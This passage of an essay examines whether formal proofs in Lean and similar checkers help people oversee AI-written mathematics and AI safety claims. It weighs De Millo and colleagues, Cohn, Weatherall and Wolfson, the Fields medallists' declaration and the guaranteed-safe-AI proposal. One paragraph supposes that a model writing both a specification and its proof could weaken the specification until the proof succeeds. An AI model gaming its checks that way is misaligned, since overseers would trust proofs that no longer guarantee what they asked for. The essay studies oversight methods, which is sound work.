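Claims about the world are harder still. Miranda suspects that most of what people care about can be expressed mathematically, including love. Even if a suitable formal statement exists, the overseer still has to recognize it. De Millo and colleagues argue that formal methods can't remove this step, because the move from people's informal requirements to a formal program has to be informal.

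The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, objects to separating the question from the answer. He argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. Non-mathematicians often don't ask the mathematical question whose answer would help them most. On this view, an overseer who doesn't understand the subject may check a statement carefully and still approve the wrong one.

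Miranda agrees that the person has to understand the question, but replies that this is much easier than understanding the proof. The reply works for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement a schoolchild can understand, but it works less well when most of the effort goes into understanding the question, as in the car example.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo and colleagues have a more general objection to formal proofs of programs, which they call verifications. They describe an ordinary mathematical proof as a message. Its author tells colleagues about it, writes it up and sends it to a journal. If other mathematicians find it interesting, they restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other fields. Each step can expose a mistake, so people come to trust a theorem that survives them all.

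Verifications are long and tedious, and De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would want to read, generalize or borrow from them, so people would have to believe them blindly or not at all. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line verification with the message "VERIFIED". They considered fully automatic verification out of the question and predicted that the message for a real program would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

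That prediction was wrong. Researchers have since verified the core of an operating system, and AI systems write formal proofs that run to millions of lines. The claim that a verification is worthless unless people read it is also wrong about the individual steps, because the proof checker's kernel checks every one. A note on *Letter to the Editor*, which replied to the 1979 paper in the same journal, credits the paper with some excellent observations but objects that it presented only two options, an engineering approach that ignores verification and an unrealistic view held only by verification's most naive supporters.

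The paper's own examples also show how unreliable the social process can be. De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and say that any sizable group understands and believes only a tiny fraction of them. A faulty proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. An American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's work. The Japanese group withdrew to reconsider only after a third group's proof supported the American result. An overseer often has a single AI-written argument that nobody else will read or use, so the social process offers little protection.

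The social process still matters for the parts that the kernel can't check. When many people use the same Mathlib definition to prove different theorems, one of them is likely to run into any mistake in it. A definition that an AI system wrote for a single proof hasn't been tested this way. This is a reason to prefer statements built from widely used definitions, even when a custom definition would be shorter.

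De Millo and colleagues also argue that proving a program meets its specification is useful only if people derived the two independently. In practice, programmers change the program to fit the specification and revise the specification based on how the program fails. The problem is worse if one model writes both, because it can weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. An overseer can reduce this risk by finalizing the specification before the model starts work.

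Finally, De Millo and colleagues warn that people who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, the failure is massive. They call this the Titanic effect. Their example is Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified. One design decision doesn't show how common this behavior is, but a formal proof could help an overseer catch more errors in the argument and still lead to a less safe system. A comparison of catch rates would miss this risk.

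### Correctness and the value of a proof

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof formally correct if someone could translate it into a formal system. A proof has epistemic value, in their sense, if it can do what mathematicians need proofs to do, such as helping them understand the objects they study.

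Correctness isn't sufficient to make a proof valuable, because a machine could prove endless theorems that are trivial or unrelated to anything mathematicians care about. A correct proof may also give no idea why its theorem is true. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that correctness isn't necessary either, pointing to errors that led to important discoveries. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* (1895) launched the field of algebraic topology although it was full of mistakes. One false claim in it led to the Poincaré conjecture, which inspired more than a century of new mathematics.

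Jeremy Avigad and others argue instead that an informal proof justifies its theorem only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. They could reply that Poincaré's mistaken arguments were failed attempts at proofs, however fruitful. Weatherall and Wolfson largely concede this, accepting that an incorrect proof doesn't justify anything by itself and that mathematicians ultimately need correct arguments. In their view, the value lies in the whole process of proposing, testing and repairing arguments.

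An overseer who has to accept or reject an argument needs to know whether its conclusion is justified, and Weatherall and Wolfson deliberately do not focus on that question. Poincaré's error helped later mathematicians, but it would not have helped an engineer who relied on the false claim. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to judge AI mathematics by the number of checked proofs, but a weak reason for an overseer to skip formal checking.

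They observe, more relevantly, that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalizing the disputed argument. One reason they give is that translation is difficult, but AI has made it much faster. Another is that a failed attempt may reflect the limits of a particular formal system, which faster translation doesn't change. There are exceptions. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) note in *After Math* that one purpose of formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture was to find out whether an argument that people could understand but not easily check was really a proof.

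Weatherall and Wolfson compare formal logic to an engineer's model of the strain on a bridge. The model can show where the design may be weak, though it doesn't hold the bridge up. They also quote the mathematician Yuri Manin, who thought the hardest part of checking a proof is usually dealing with inadequate definitions, and that flaws are "quite detectable" once everything has a strict definition. If Manin was right, Miranda's proposal leaves the hardest part to the person. But Manin wrote this in 1998 about proofs by people, and flaws may be much harder to detect in an AI-written proof with thousands of steps.

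### Understanding as the aim

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warn that producing verdicts of "true" and "false" ever faster could destroy the conditions that new ideas need to develop.

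Checking every proof in Lean would not answer this complaint, because it isn't mainly about errors. The medallists also point out that people learn to ask new questions through the years they spend learning to produce answers. If AI takes over that work, fewer people may develop the judgment that Miranda's proposal requires of overseers. The declaration raises this concern but gives no data on whether it is happening.

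De Toffoli and Duede distinguish logical proofs, which a machine can check, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp and use. In the past, nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it, but AI can now supply a logical proof without an intelligible one. The two accepted that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations made the result certain, but were not yet convinced that the accompanying manuscript gave mathematicians the understanding they wanted. Cohn similarly complains that AI solutions may be correct and contain new ideas, but are often so messy that reading them carefully is exceptionally unpleasant.

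De Toffoli and Duede consider the opposite failure at least as serious, because an argument can convey a grand idea without establishing its conclusion.

Understanding also helps an overseer when circumstances change. Suppose a Lean proof shows that the car's average speed is 40 km/h. If the trip gains a third leg at another speed, that result doesn't give the new average, but an overseer who understands why the slower leg counts for more can work it out, or at least recognize a bad answer.

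Other mathematicians think the declaration puts too much weight on understanding. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the declaration but says that mathematicians' attitudes vary. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others mainly want understanding and value solving problems as a way to get it. Gowers doesn't want to call either attitude wrong.

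Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that formally verified machine proofs add to mathematicians' tools, since mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested. This argument works when people can safely use a result without understanding its proof. It doesn't help someone who has to decide whether the formal statement is the right one.

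In the second response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results. But Doğan points out that universities and journals have for decades rewarded people for the number of papers they produce, and regrets that the medallists did not push for a different reward system.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires each paper for its 2027 edition to have a video in which an author explains the work. The video tests understanding separately from correctness, since authors may fluently explain a wrong proof or be unable to explain one that Lean has accepted. Some authors may also find mistakes while preparing the video. But authors can rehearse it or read from a script that a model wrote, and viewers can't interrupt with questions, so it is a weaker test than the emails in which Katz kept questioning Wiles.

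### Proofs about AI systems in the world

Overseers often want to know whether an AI system will behave safely, which is a claim about the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose to support such claims with formal guarantees. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
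- A verifier produces a proof, which others can inspect, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system drives a delivery vehicle at speed $v$. It takes $t$ seconds to react to an obstacle and then brakes with deceleration $a$, so its stopping distance is

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The specification requires the vehicle to stop within 20 meters, the distance at which its sensors detect obstacles. At 10 meters per second, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, the vehicle travels 5 meters before braking and 10 meters while braking. The total is 15 meters, so the verifier can prove that the vehicle meets the specification.

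On an icy road, the brakes may slow the vehicle at only 2 meters per second squared. The stopping distance is then 5 + 25 = 30 meters, and the vehicle hits the obstacle even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification can fail too. If it counts only objects more than half a meter tall as obstacles, the proof does not cover a crawling child.

Critics of the proposal argue that most of the risk lies here. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson points out that biology and other sciences have no complete set of rules to put into a world model, and that accurate data on starting conditions are hard to get. A verifier can't make up for either problem. For a system that talks to people, the model might have to predict how a conversation will affect someone's beliefs or health, which is much harder than predicting a stopping distance.

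Supporters can reply that a safety argument in prose depends on the same assumptions, often without stating them. A world model can also allow for uncertainty. If the deceleration may be anywhere from 2 to 8 meters per second squared, the verifier will reject any speed above 8 meters per second, at which the worst-case stopping distance is 4 + 16 = 20 meters. The overseer can then ask a tire expert whether the minimum of 2 is low enough. This is an advantage, but it depends on someone having thought of ice. The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks in well-understood surroundings, where people are less likely to have missed something important.

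Engineers faced a similar question before the proposal. For a dangerous system such as an aircraft, they often write a safety argument, which explains how test results and other evidence show that it is safe enough. Some researchers wanted to write these arguments in formal logic. In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Graydon surveyed their work and found that they had hardly tested the benefits they claimed. Formal logic could expose an invalid inference, but it could also limit the reviewers to people who can read it, so a brake expert who can't might never see the assumption about ice.

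In the later experiment, people judged robot specifications no better in English than in formulas, but the experiment covers only part of this question because it used short specifications for a game. A direct test would give reviewers complete safety arguments in both forms, with errors planted in the evidence and assumptions as well as the logic.

### What experiments could settle

Cohn and Miranda disagree partly about whether people can recognize an unfaithful formal statement without understanding its proof, which an experiment could test. Researchers could give two groups of overseers the same statements, some of them unfaithful. One group would study an explanation of the proof, and the other would spend the same time studying the definitions. If the first group caught more unfaithful statements without raising more false alarms, the result would support Cohn. The result may well differ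 between a theorem about whole numbers and a specification for a hospital's software.

Researchers could also test the Titanic effect by showing engineers the same system with and without a formal proof and comparing how many safeguards they keep. For guaranteed safe AI, they could remove an important assumption from a safety argument and compare how often reviewers notice that it is missing from a prose version and from an explicit world model.

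Other disagreements are about what oversight is for, and they would remain even if formal proof let people catch every error. Suppose an AI system refuses someone's application for a benefit, and a proof assistant confirms that the refusal follows from a faithful formal version of the rules. If the official reviewing the refusal only has to stop wrong decisions, the proof is enough, and requiring the official to understand it would only delay the decision. But if the official also has to explain the refusal to the applicant or judge whether the rules are fair, knowing that the refusal follows from the rules is not enough.

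The medallists make both kinds of claim. Experiments can't show that understanding is the proper goal of mathematics. But the medallists also worry that people will lose the ability to ask good questions as AI takes over answering them, and researchers could test that prediction by following students over several years.
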